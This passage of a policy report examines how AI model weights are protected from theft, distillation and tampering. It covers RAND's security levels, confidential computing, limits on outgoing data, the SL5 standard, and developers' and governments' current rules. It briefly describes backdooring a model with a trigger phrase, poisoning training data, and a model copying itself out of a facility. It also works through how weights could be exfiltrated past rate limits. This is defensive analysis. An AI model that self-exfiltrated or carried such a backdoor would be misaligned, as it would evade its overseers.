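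The custody argument applies to only some of these secrets. There is little reason to keep a developer's research notes or training code at a foreign data center that only runs finished models, though the copy of the weights there would reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A foreign facility that trained new models would hold much more, but most of the people who know the methods would still be in the developer's own offices.

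### Distillation

A developer can also copy some of a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means asking the model questions, collecting its answers, and training another model to produce similar ones. The developer still has to do the training, and usually starts from a model that is already fairly capable. RAND's 2024 list included both distillation and *model extraction*, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct the model itself.

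Developers routinely distill their own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has described using its R1 model to train smaller ones. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which the large American developers forbid in their terms of service.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still distilling American models and getting around the measures meant to stop it. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a business customer could easily make in ordinary work, so a developer looking at one account at a time would have trouble telling a fraudulent account from a real customer's.

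DeepSeek had already answered a similar charge in material published with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. Its researchers wrote that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders struggle to settle such disputes because the strongest evidence is in the accuser's account records and the accused company's training data.

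DeepSeek's progress also has other explanations, so a cheap and capable Chinese model is not in itself proof of distillation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit DeepSeek's competitive results on several benchmarks at least partly to algorithmic innovations, which let it use about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They add that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run left out earlier research and experiments, and that analysts estimated its total hardware spending at well over $500 million.

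Better data center security, even in the United States, does almost nothing to stop distillation, because rivals copy some of a model's abilities through the same service that paying customers use. A rival that can get much of what it wants through fake accounts also has less reason to risk stealing the weights.

### Sabotage and tampering

An attacker who can reach the weights may also be able to change them. They could damage a training run to waste a competitor's time and money, or train the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input and then do something harmful. They could also try to plant misleading text in the training data without entering the building. RAND left such attacks out of its list because it was studying theft.

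A facility cut off from the internet can still be sabotaged. RAND lists Iran's nuclear program among its examples of severe breaches at organizations that had invested heavily in security. In that attack, the Stuxnet software damaged uranium centrifuges.

Tampering is probably harder to detect during training than afterward. An operator can check a finished model for tampering by comparing it with a trusted copy, but weights change constantly during training, so there is no such copy to compare them with. A government that worries about tampering therefore has a reason to treat a foreign facility that trains models more strictly than one that only runs them, even if both hold equally valuable weights.

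## What protections does a training facility need?

The protection a training facility needs depends on who is trying to break in. RAND therefore matched its five classes of attacker with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should stop attackers in the matching class and all less capable ones. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it.

### The five security levels

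| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Passwords plus a second proof of identity, a log of who opens the weights, basic encryption, an ordinary commercial data center |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, stronger encryption, guards, break-in tests by an outside company |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed copies, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two-person approval, background checks, two independent layers of defense |
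| SL4 | Routine operations of the most capable states | Weights on physically separate machines, a hardware cap on outgoing data, confidential computing, no phones or laptops nearby, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations of those states | A network with no outside connection or special hardware that cannot release the weights, armed guards, nobody working alone, eight layers |

RAND counts a layer of defense as independent only if it would still hold after every other layer had failed. If an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each independent layer, the chance of getting through all of them is one in 100 with two layers, one in 10,000 with four, and one in 100 million with eight. Real layers often share a weakness, such as the same administrator or chip maker, so the attacker's actual chance is higher.

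Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another. For example, even the best encryption won't protect model weights from an engineer who holds the key and takes a bribe.

RAND meant its lists of measures as a rough guide to the minimum for each level. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND defined SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations.

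### Fewer copies and fewer people

At SL2, a researcher may copy the weights to another server inside the company as long as the security team can find the copy. From SL3 on, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places. Making another copy, for example to open a new data center, requires approval from several people, including a senior executive.

RAND suggested limits on the number of people with each kind of access:

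- 20 people who may make copies of the weights.
- 50 people who may work with the weights directly, on an isolated network.
- 100 people who may run their own programs on the weights, with a cap on how much data they can take out.

Its experts disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to model weights. Some said a developer could not secure its weights without cutting access to the low tens of people, while others called such cuts unnecessary or unworkable.

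Most employees don't need to read the weights to use the model, so a developer can give them an interface that accepts and returns text. Researchers who adjust a model need more access, and a poorly designed tool can expose all the weights. For example, if a function returns any one weight on request, an employee could copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times. RAND noted that much of the software researchers use to debug and study models gives them full access to the weights.

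Two people must approve any change to the code that guards the weights. At SL4 the change must also wait at least 24 hours, so that an intruder who has taken over several employees' computers can't propose and approve it overnight.

Training facilities also need to vet their employees. RAND recommended background checks for all employees at SL3, with further screening every six months for those who can access the weights. It cited a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data, which found that in almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. For SL4, RAND suggested a program like the one the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons.

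*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts jobs into five tiers of sensitivity. The company interviews people in the top two tiers and their references. It rescreens people in the top tier every 13 months and monitors them closely in between. Only people in the top tier may enter the protected area without an escort, and at least two authorized people must be there at all times.

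A private company cannot investigate its staff as thoroughly as a government can. It has to rely on records it can lawfully obtain, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state trying to plant or recruit an employee. They also note that privacy laws in California and Illinois may restrict monitoring, and they have not settled what would count as equivalent screening for foreign citizens or for offices abroad. That screening question would apply to most of the staff of an operator in Abu Dhabi or Kuala Lumpur.

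### Encryption and confidential computing

*Encryption at rest* protects the weights on a disk, and *encryption in transit* protects them as they cross a network. The operator keeps the key in a separate system, so someone who steals the disk can't read the weights. Neither kind protects the weights while the model is running, because the chip has to work with them decrypted.

*Confidential computing* is meant to fill that gap. It uses a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed-off area of the hardware like the one that Nvidia built into the H100. In outline, it works like this:

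1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip, where even the data center's administrators can't read it.
2. When the chip starts up, it computes a fingerprint of the software loaded on it and signs the fingerprint with a protected key.
3. The owner of the weights, who may be on another continent, checks the signature and the fingerprint. This step is called *attestation*. If the chip is genuine and the software is the approved version, the owner sends the weights in a form that only the sealed-off area can unlock.
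4. The chip decrypts the weights inside that area, runs the model, and releases only the answers.

If confidential computing worked perfectly, a developer could run its model in a data center without trusting the people who operate it. RAND's experts were nearly unanimous that it was the right next step, but RAND judged in 2024 that the versions for AI chips were not ready for everyday use.

By 2026, confidential computing was closer to commercial use. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring it to the services that customers use. They still found a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products. Operators have to manage keys for huge numbers of chips, and they have trouble monitoring a system or investigating a break-in when they can't look inside the sealed-off area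 where the computation runs. Most of the work concerns finished models rather than training, although a training facility holds the developer's data, methods and months of checkpoints as well as the weights.

Confidential computing has four other weaknesses:

- **Physical attack.** Chip makers don't promise that the sealed-off area will withstand someone who has the chip on a workbench. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial products exclude physical attacks from the threats they are designed to stop.
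- **Dependence on other parts.** On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H100, the protection relies partly on the server's ordinary processor. A flaw in that processor's own sealed-off area could expose the AI chip.
- **Combinations of approved steps.** Each operation that the chip accepts may be safe by itself, while a hostile server runs several in an order that leaks data. Current products have no mechanism to prevent this.
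- **The answers themselves.** A customer can still use the model's answers for distillation.

The physical weakness of confidential computing matters most for the custody argument, because a foreign operator, or a government that takes over its building, has physical access to the chips. Confidential computing therefore protects well against a dishonest administrator who has only software access, but much less well against a host country with a well-equipped laboratory.

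### Hardware that cannot release the weights

Organizations that vouch for the identity of websites keep their most important secret keys in *hardware security modules*, sealed devices that use a key to sign data but never release the key. RAND proposed a similar device for AI. It would hold the weights, run or adjust the model on request, and return the results. It would have no function for releasing the weights, and its casing would resist tampering.

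Ordinary confidential computing depends on approved software to keep the weights inside. The proposed device would enforce that restriction in its circuits, and no employee or group of employees could override it. RAND thought the device would be far more robust than anything else on its list.

In 2024 RAND knew of no such tamper-proof module, and it left many design questions open. A frontier model runs on many linked chips, so the modules would have to exchange data quickly without letting the weights leak. Training is harder still, because the chips must keep their copies of the weights synchronized. An attacker might also work out the weights from the results of many requests to adjust the model. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked such a module eighth in importance among AI security priorities and confidential computing fourth.

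### Limits on how fast data can leave

An operator can exploit the sheer size of the weights by connecting the machines that hold them to the outside through a deliberately slow link. Even a thief who has defeated every other protection then needs a long time to get the weights out:

time to leak = size of the weights ÷ rate of outgoing data

For the two-terabyte model in the earlier example, a theft takes six months at about 127 kilobytes a second:

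2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 127,000 bytes per second ≈ 15.7 million seconds ≈ 6 months

That is about one megabit per second. A one-gigabit connection is a thousand times faster and could carry the same weights away in four and a half hours. The cap has to be built into the hardware, for example by using a cable that can't carry data any faster, because an intruder could change a software setting.

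The thief may not need all two terabytes. RAND advised defenders to assume that a thief will take only four bits per weight, which shrinks this model to 500 gigabytes. Many models also consist of parts that specialize in different inputs, and RAND thought a quarter of such a model might be dangerous. A quarter of the four-bit version is 125 gigabytes. The table shows how long each theft would take under the 127-kilobyte cap and three limits that RAND suggested.

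| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights (2 TB) | Four-bit version (500 GB) | A quarter of that (125 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 kilobytes a second | 6 months | 46 days | 11 days |
| 50 gigabytes a month (SL5, isolated network) | 40 months | 10 months | 2.5 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (SL4) | 20 years | 5 years | 15 months |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (SL3, one interface for researchers) | 571 years | 143 years | 36 years |

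The SL5 limit is looser than the SL4 limit for a model of this size because RAND set it at a fixed number of gigabytes, however large the model is. SL5 also requires several people to review and approve everything that leaves the isolated network, and everything must leave on storage devices far too small to hold the weights.

RAND also suggested that approved researchers could each have a monthly allowance of one gigabyte. One dishonest researcher would need more than 40 years to remove the four-bit version. But a cap on the total is safer than a cap on each person, because 50 researchers working together, or one intruder with all 50 accounts, could remove it in ten months.

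#### Why a busy AI service needs more than a rate limit

A slow link suits a training facility, which sends out little except test results and, occasionally, a finished model. A service with many customers has to send out much more. A token is about four bytes of text, so the eight-chip server in the earlier example, which produces about 1,000 tokens a second, sends out about four kilobytes a second. The cap of 127 kilobytes a second would allow about 32 such servers.

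In that example, the 11,600 servers serving 100 million people would together send out about 46 megabytes of text a second, 365 times the cap. An outgoing link with enough capacity for that text could carry out the full two terabytes in 12 hours.

RAND would let an operator treat each server as a separate protected system with its own cap. For this model, the SL4 limit is about 3.2 kilobytes a second, slightly less than the text output of one busy server. But an intruder who controlled all 11,600 servers could copy a different piece of the model from each one and have the whole four-bit version in less than four hours, without any server exceeding its cap.

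The service therefore also needs a *narrow interface*, which lets out only answers. At SL4, RAND recommended placing simple, specialized hardware between the weights and the outside world to pass requests in and answers out. This hardware could not run any other program, and an intruder would have to defeat it before they could exploit the link's capacity. If the interface has a flaw, the rate limit restricts the damage.

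An intruder might also disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary answers, so Thiergart and colleagues recommend monitoring for hidden data. They also suggest reducing legitimate traffic, for example by removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the protected area, so that the operator can set a lower cap. They have not yet proposed a figure for the cap, and they warn that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output people need.

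Limits on individual customers help less. RAND suggested a limit per account, such as 100 tokens a second. Under that limit, the 24,000 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported could together collect 2.4 million tokens a second.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about rate limits. Some called them extremely useful and thought legitimate users would hardly notice them. Others thought they would be ineffective and would badly disrupt normal work. Judging by the arithmetic, a tight limit is probably workable at a facility that only trains models, but not at one that serves millions of people.

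### Buildings, suppliers and isolated networks

At SL3, anyone walking in from a public space has to get past at least two locked doors or guarded checkpoints to reach the machines. Guards search for intruders about once an hour and for hidden devices about once a month. At SL4, even two employees acting together can't enter without someone else's approval.

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the American rules for rooms where officials handle the most secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, usually without windows. People enter through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so nobody can slip in behind an authorized person.

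The shell also has to block signals. Computers give off faint radio waves and cause small changes in the power supply, and a skilled spy can sometimes reconstruct data from these signals. Thiergart and colleagues want the racks that hold the most sensitive machines to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, though they haven't settled whether the racks need that much.

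A tampered chip or network card could defeat all of these protections from the inside. At SL3, RAND wanted any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as the developer itself. At SL4, it wanted experts to audit the code inside every piece of hardware, and it named GPUs and network cards as especially large gaps. It also thought popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict review, because each program depends on so many others. At SL5, a developer would use only products it had made itself or obtained from an extremely reliable source.

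No AI developer could replace all its suppliers within a few years, so Thiergart and colleagues rely more on testing. A developer would test a sample of its AI chips before accepting a delivery, and inspect critical parts with methods such as X-rays. It would also encrypt the links between its sites twice, with devices from two manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product would not expose the data.

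The most drastic measure is a network with no connection to the outside world. Thiergart and colleagues divide such a network into two zones. Researchers do most of their work in the outer zone, where they can write and test programs quickly. The inner zone consists of *weight enclaves*, which contain the machines that train and run the most sensitive models. Only tested and signed programs can run there. AI models that design and run their own experiments do so in the outer zone, under tight restrictions. The same barriers would hinder a model that tried to copy itself out of the facility, though the draft has no measures specifically against this.

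An enclave must fit inside a single facility and can't have a direct network link to another enclave, so staff would have to carry large files between sites on encrypted drives. These rules might make it impossible to train one model at several sites at once, as some developers want to do, because the sites normally have to exchange very large updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative alternative form of training in which couriers carry the updates once a day.

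An isolated network can't serve the public either. The draft covers training and internal use, and its main example is a developer that has almost automated its AI research and earns more from using its model internally than from selling access. In *Security*, a talk given before the draft came out, Thiergart (2025) left open whether a developer could keep serving its models to others at SL5 at all. Companies usually build data centers abroad to serve nearby customers, which requires an internet connection.

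### The SL5 standard

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues, released in March 2026 as version 0.1, is the first detailed attempt to turn RAND's top security level into requirements. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort founded in March 2025. About 100 people from AI developers, data center companies and government security are involved in the task force's technical work. The draft's acknowledgments include the heads of security at OpenAI and at Fluidstack, a data center company.

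The group wrote the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Many of the controls leave details for each organization to fill in. One, for example, calls for entry chambers with interlocking doors at locations the organization chooses, and the overlay specifies every entrance and exit of the protected area. Companies that already follow the catalog can therefore see what SL5 would add.

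The overlay covers 43 controls in 10 families. The largest families are system and communications protection, with 11 controls, and supply-chain risk, with nine. The controls for AI chips are specific, but six of the nine supply-chain controls mostly refer the reader to existing federal guidance.

Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard to withstand an operation comparable to one with 1,000 people whose knowledge is years ahead of the public state of the art, several years to work, and a budget of up to $1 billion. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to.

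That goal explains why the draft covers only part of what SL5 requires. The group began with the measures that take longest to prepare:

- **Chips.** A manufacturer has to include security features before it sends a design to the factory, and developing them takes years. A customer who waits until the chips are on sale is too late to influence them.
- **Buildings.** Shielding, unbroken walls and separate power equipment are part of the construction. Adding them to a data center full of running machines would be slow and expensive, if it was possible at all.
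- **People.** A company needs time to set up a vetting system and put its staff through it.

RAND estimated in 2024 that the measures needed against the most capable states might take five years to develop and put in place, which also gives a date of about 2029. A government that wanted SL5 at a foreign site by then would have to influence the building plans and chip orders well in advance, because a security condition attached to a license just before the chips shipped would come too late.

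The draft is voluntary, and a company's own security chief would certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask whether self-certification would give meaningful assurance. By mid-2026 the team had moved on to prototypes of mock SL5 data centers, according to MATS, a research training program.

### The cost in money and research speed

IFP published a proposal, co-written by an author of the RAND report, for a national program to reach SL5. It puts the cost of full-scale facilities at "tens of billions" of dollars. The government would own them, and private partners would help run them. Before that, the Defense or Energy Department would build small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train new ones. In an emergency, the pilot sites could also house a model that proved more dangerous after training than its developer expected.

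The lower levels cost less but still need many people. RAND thought a developer at SL3 needed a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5% of its staff if that was more, and a developer at SL4 needed about 100 people. For a company with 4,000 employees, the 5% rule would mean a team of 200.

The effect on research speed is harder to measure, and the available estimates are judgments. Thiergart said that compartmentalizing information as strictly as American secret programs do would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI developers. She also thought that government security clearances were too slow for the industry, that developers couldn't replace their many foreign engineers, and that few engineers would move to a data center in the desert.

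Protecting training methods would slow research more than protecting weights would, because researchers use and discuss the methods every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the top two levels of protection for methods could require separate, shielded workplaces and limits on researchers' travel and communication. Gekker and colleagues add that very strict personnel rules can drive away talented people and leave a company dependent on the few employees with full access.

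A developer that accepts these costs alone may fall behind competitors that don't. IFP also points out that a company suffers only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, so it has less reason to pay for protection than the country as a whole. These are reasons to require security through export licenses or domestic law. IFP itself proposes only that the government develop the tools now and decide later whether anyone must use them, so that research doesn't slow down in the meantime.

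### Can any system keep out a determined state?

In 2024 RAND judged that standard products and methods could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. IFP's proposal says that no existing facility or security plan can both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such an attacker. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, developers' current best practice falls short of SL5, and on the present path developers will probably automate AI research before they reach it.

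These three judgments are not fully independent, because many of the same people contributed to them. A RAND report author also co-wrote IFP's proposal, and the SL5 Task Force took its definition of SL5 from RAND. Some contributors also have a commercial interest. Several who worked on Gekker and colleagues' agenda are employed by Irregular, which sells security tests to AI developers, and the agenda discloses that the company could profit from the recommendations.

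Still, the claim covers only the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority. A data center abroad could keep few copies of the weights, screen its staff carefully, use confidential computing and offer only a narrow interface, all while serving customers. Those measures would make theft much harder for criminals, employees and many state agencies. Keeping out a top-priority operation by a state such as China would require equipment that doesn't yet exist or isolation that would cut off the customers.

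## How well are AI developers' facilities protected now?

The leading American developers publish too little about their security for an outsider to place them precisely on RAND's scale. Their documents suggest that they aim to stop criminals and ordinary employees from stealing weights, but they do not promise to stop a capable state that specifically targets them.

### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic has protected its most powerful models under its ASL-3 standard since May 22, 2025. (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale, which doesn't line up exactly with RAND's.) In its policy from that month, Anthropic set a goal of being "highly protected against non-state attackers" who try to steal the weights. The standard covers attacks by activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorist organizations, corporate spies and employees. It covers state hackers only when they attack broadly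 with known methods, not when they target Anthropic specifically with new ones.

Eight days before the ASL-3 standard took effect, Anthropic narrowed what it covered. The earlier wording excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new wording excluded every sophisticated insider and every insider working for a state. RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates, so ASL-3 covers somewhat less than SL3. The standard would probably still cover an engineer as clumsy as Linwei Ding, who copied Google's documents to a personal account, but it would not cover one recruited and trained by an intelligence service.

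In its May 2025 report on ASL-3, Anthropic described limits on outgoing bandwidth, approval by two people for sensitive access, and control over the software on employees' computers. These measures resemble those on RAND's list.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risks from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused development to improve its protections while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

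Anthropic's list of recommendations for all developers and its list of its own commitments differ most on security. If a model could replace the few experts able to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic thinks every developer of such a model would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", but on its own it promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also recommends SL4 for models that automate AI research or double the pace of AI progress. Its own plan for those models is a set of projects, including research into defenses against the best-resourced attackers. If Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind, it would meet the standard it recommends for all developers, delaying development if necessary.

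In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had reached the threshold for automated research, based on the progress it expected rather than progress it had observed. By Anthropic's account, then, at least one developer now has models that need about SL4 protection.

The projects are not finished. Anthropic reports on them in its public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which it updated on October 19. Its main security goal is to complete a "strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 1, 2027. In October it added the physical security of data centers to that goal because it is building more of its own. Another goal, due by January 1, 2027, is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for signs of theft or sabotage. Anthropic had expected to achieve most of its goals by the time its models could automate research, which it thought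 plausible in early 2027, but it declared that threshold met before either deadline.

The roadmap also reports progress on isolated networks, the most drastic measure in the SL5 draft. In May, Anthropic doubted that they were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and was doing ordinary work in it to measure the loss of productivity, though it had put little effort into the physical side. It planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future", but a prototype doesn't protect the weights of the models that customers use every day.

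Anthropic also says that it cannot promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers, which limits what a reader can infer from the rest of the document.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that sell shares to the public must warn buyers of the risks, and Anthropic did so in its *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26. According to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), Anthropic described model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft, and said that outsiders had tried to copy its models by distillation and other means. The company also admitted that its measures for complying with export controls had not always worked, and that it had itself reported violations to the government.

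The filing mentions a September 2025 case in which Anthropic concluded with "high confidence" that a Chinese state-supported group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organizations. The group used the model as customers do and didn't need to steal it, but the case shows that state hackers already find Anthropic's models useful.

Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning about weights is not evidence of a break-in. But the warning is about attacks by states, which ASL-3 mostly doesn't cover.

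### OpenAI, Google and xAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, sorts dangerous capabilities into "high" and "critical" levels. For models at the high level, OpenAI requires security controls such as restricted access, layered defenses and independent audits, but it does not match these controls to RAND's levels. For models at the critical level, OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

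On September 1, 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said it would release the model broadly but at first limit the most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such limits don't apply to someone who has stolen the weights, so a developer that relies on them has more reason to prevent theft.

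Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. It recommended SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for models that automate it. Like Anthropic, Google presented the levels partly as advice to the industry, since one company's precautions do little for society if others don't take them. The two companies differ by about one level on biological weapons, where Anthropic applies ASL-3.

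Elon Musk's xAI said in its August 2025 framework that its security was enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models, but it did not claim that its security would stop a state.

### Outside estimates

The clearest outside estimate is from Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force. In her talk, published on May 30, 2025, she judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might have started on SL4, and some were much lower. She did not say which companies were at which level, and said the estimate was her own, "not publicly stated anywhere".

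Thiergart worked with people from across the industry, so she probably knew more than the public, but nobody can check her reasoning. Her estimate fits the developers' promises at the time, since Anthropic had put ASL-3 into effect that month.

It is now 18 months old, and developers have added protections since then, but they have not necessarily moved up a level. RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop, and attackers now have AI models that are good at finding software flaws. A data center may therefore have needed to improve after May 2025 just to stay at the same level.

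Some of Anthropic's security lapses in 2026 were basic mistakes, much simpler than the attacks a state would attempt. In March, the company revealed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model because its publishing system made files public by default, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Later that month, it accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code application. *Closing the AI Security Gap* treats these lapses and outsiders' access to Mythos Preview in April as a worrying cluster.

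None of the three incidents is known to have exposed weights, and a developer can guard its weights far better than its blog drafts, so the incidents are weak evidence about the security of the machines that hold weights. They do show that a company with a detailed security policy can still misconfigure a setting, which is one of the vulnerabilities RAND lists.

A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that the best-protected developers are near SL3 and have some SL4 measures, while others are lower. This guess is based on one expert's judgment from 2025 and on companies' descriptions of their own security, so it could easily be one level too high or too low.

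### Why outsiders can check so little

A developer that published its defenses in full would help attackers get past them. Anthropic gives this and protecting its intellectual property as reasons for removing parts of its roadmap before publication, though all its full-time employees can read the complete version. The same problem affects its risk reports. The first one under the new policy, published in February 2026, is more than 100 pages long, but its list of notable security controls takes up about one page.

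Independent reviewers could read the secret parts of a report and publish a judgment. Anthropic's policy provides for this, but requires a full review only when a report both covers models past the threshold for automated research and omits so much that a reader couldn't judge the overall risk. Reviewers have 30 days to comment. They must be experts in testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is a different skill from testing a data center's locks and networks. Anthropic also commissions a check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures, but this check doesn't cover whether the protections work.

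Even an auditor with full access could not fully establish how secure a facility is. The auditor can confirm that a door needs two people to open it or that an outgoing link limits how much data can leave. But showing that the facility would withstand an attack by a state requires testing it with people as skilled as the state's attackers, and most of them work for governments. Experts also disagree about what SL4 and SL5 require, so two honest auditors might give the same facility different levels.

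Developers also set their own security targets. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal from November, criticizes letting companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and "how much protection is enough". It contrasts this with nuclear facilities, which the government sorts into hazard categories, each with required safeguards.

### What the law requires at home

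The broadest legal duty on American developers comes from the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the European market to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies wherever that infrastructure is located, so it can cover a training facility in Texas.

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under that chapter, a company must name the attackers it intends to stop, including outsiders who don't work for a state, as well as insiders. The chapter also lists measures such as encrypting the weights, screening staff and having outside testers check the defenses, but a company may use others that achieve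 the same ends.

An earlier draft of the code named SL3 as the minimum. The final text has no numbered level and does not specify how skilled an insider the company must be able to stop. It exempts models less capable than one anybody can download, as BIS did in the AI Diffusion Rule.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering, though they may leave out details whose publication would weaken their security. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow the published framework, but the law sets no minimum standard for security.

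It also requires a developer to report stolen weights to the state as a critical safety incident only if the theft results in death or injury. A Chinese agency could copy a frontier model and use it quietly for years without the developer having to report the theft. In its June 2026 proposal for a federal law, Anthropic (2026) borrowed California's definition of catastrophic risk but counted any unauthorized removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt.

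Federal duties depend mostly on who the customer is. In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Defense Department to develop cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI it buys, covering both software and model weights, and to include those standards in its contracts. A developer that doesn't sell to the department has no duty under that provision. Under export law, a company may also need permission to show controlled technology to some foreign employees, even inside the United States. CTB with Zhou Zhou report that Anthropic warned investors about this.

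The Trump administration has also drawn up a framework that works as an informal licensing system for AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration had not published the framework by October 13, 2026, so the public could not tell which models it covered.

The table compares these duties with the program BIS created in 2024 for approving foreign data centers in advance.

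| Rule | Whom it binds | What it asks | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Developers of the most powerful models on the EU market | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure, against attackers the developer names | The EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | A published account of security practices, which the developer must follow | The state attorney general, through the courts |
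| US defense procurement provision | Companies that supply AI to the Defense Department | Standards that the department writes | The department, through its contracts |
| Data Center VEU | Operators abroad that want advance approval for chips | Security plans that BIS accepts, with limits on who may have access | American officials, who can inspect the site |

Operators abroad need a US agency to approve their security before they can get the chips. Developers in the United States can buy the same chips without this approval, even if they use them to train a more valuable model, and can decide for themselves how to guard their buildings.

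### Is it consistent to demand more abroad?

The objection is that if AI model weights are important enough to justify inspections in Abu Dhabi, they should also justify inspections in Texas, because a stolen copy is equally useful wherever it came from. American developers hold many of the most valuable copies at home, along with the research behind them, and the best-documented theft of AI secrets took place inside Google. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) object to the present arrangement on similar grounds and want Washington to treat developers' security as a national security responsibility instead of "a private business decision".

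Suppose a model runs at two sites, one in the United States and one abroad, and each has a 10% chance of having the weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of a theft from at least one site is 19%. Strict BIS conditions that cut the foreign site's risk to 1% would lower the total to about 11%, and no conditions abroad could lower it below the 10% risk at home. Cutting the risk to 1% at both sites would lower the total to about 2%.

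The best reply is that the US government has other powers at home. The FBI can investigate a data center in Texas, prosecutors can charge a thief, and Congress can later impose a security standard on a building that already exists. None of this applies to a site in Abu Dhabi, where US leverage depends on export licenses and the host government has power over the operator. Because BIS regulates exports, it also cannot order an American company to hire guards in Texas, so its only choice may be between setting conditions abroad and setting none.

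This reply justifies extra demands abroad, such as inspections and assurances from the host government, and explains why BIS acted where it could. It does not explain why the United States has no general minimum for the security of weights at home, where a dishonest engineer or a badly configured server is just as dangerous. The power to investigate helps little if nobody notices the theft, and Congress has not used its power to set a standard. A consistent policy would set the same minimum for every site that holds equally dangerous weights, then add conditions abroad for the risks that come from the host country.

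## What security did US export rules ask of data centers abroad?

Under President Biden, BIS tried two ways of setting security conditions for data centers abroad. In October 2024 it asked operators for their own security plans and set conditions for each operator separately. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule set one list of requirements for all operators and allowed far more chips to go to those that met them.

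### The Data Center VEU program

In October 2024, an exporter needed a license to send advanced chips to the Persian Gulf or Central Asia, even if the buyer was a well-run cloud company. The Data Center VEU program let BIS approve such a buyer in advance instead. It covered every country where these chips needed a license, except those in Country Group D:5.

Officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments reviewed each application. According to the Federal Register notice, they wanted to see:

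- a list of the data center's current and potential customers
- any dealings with companies on US sanctions lists or export blacklists
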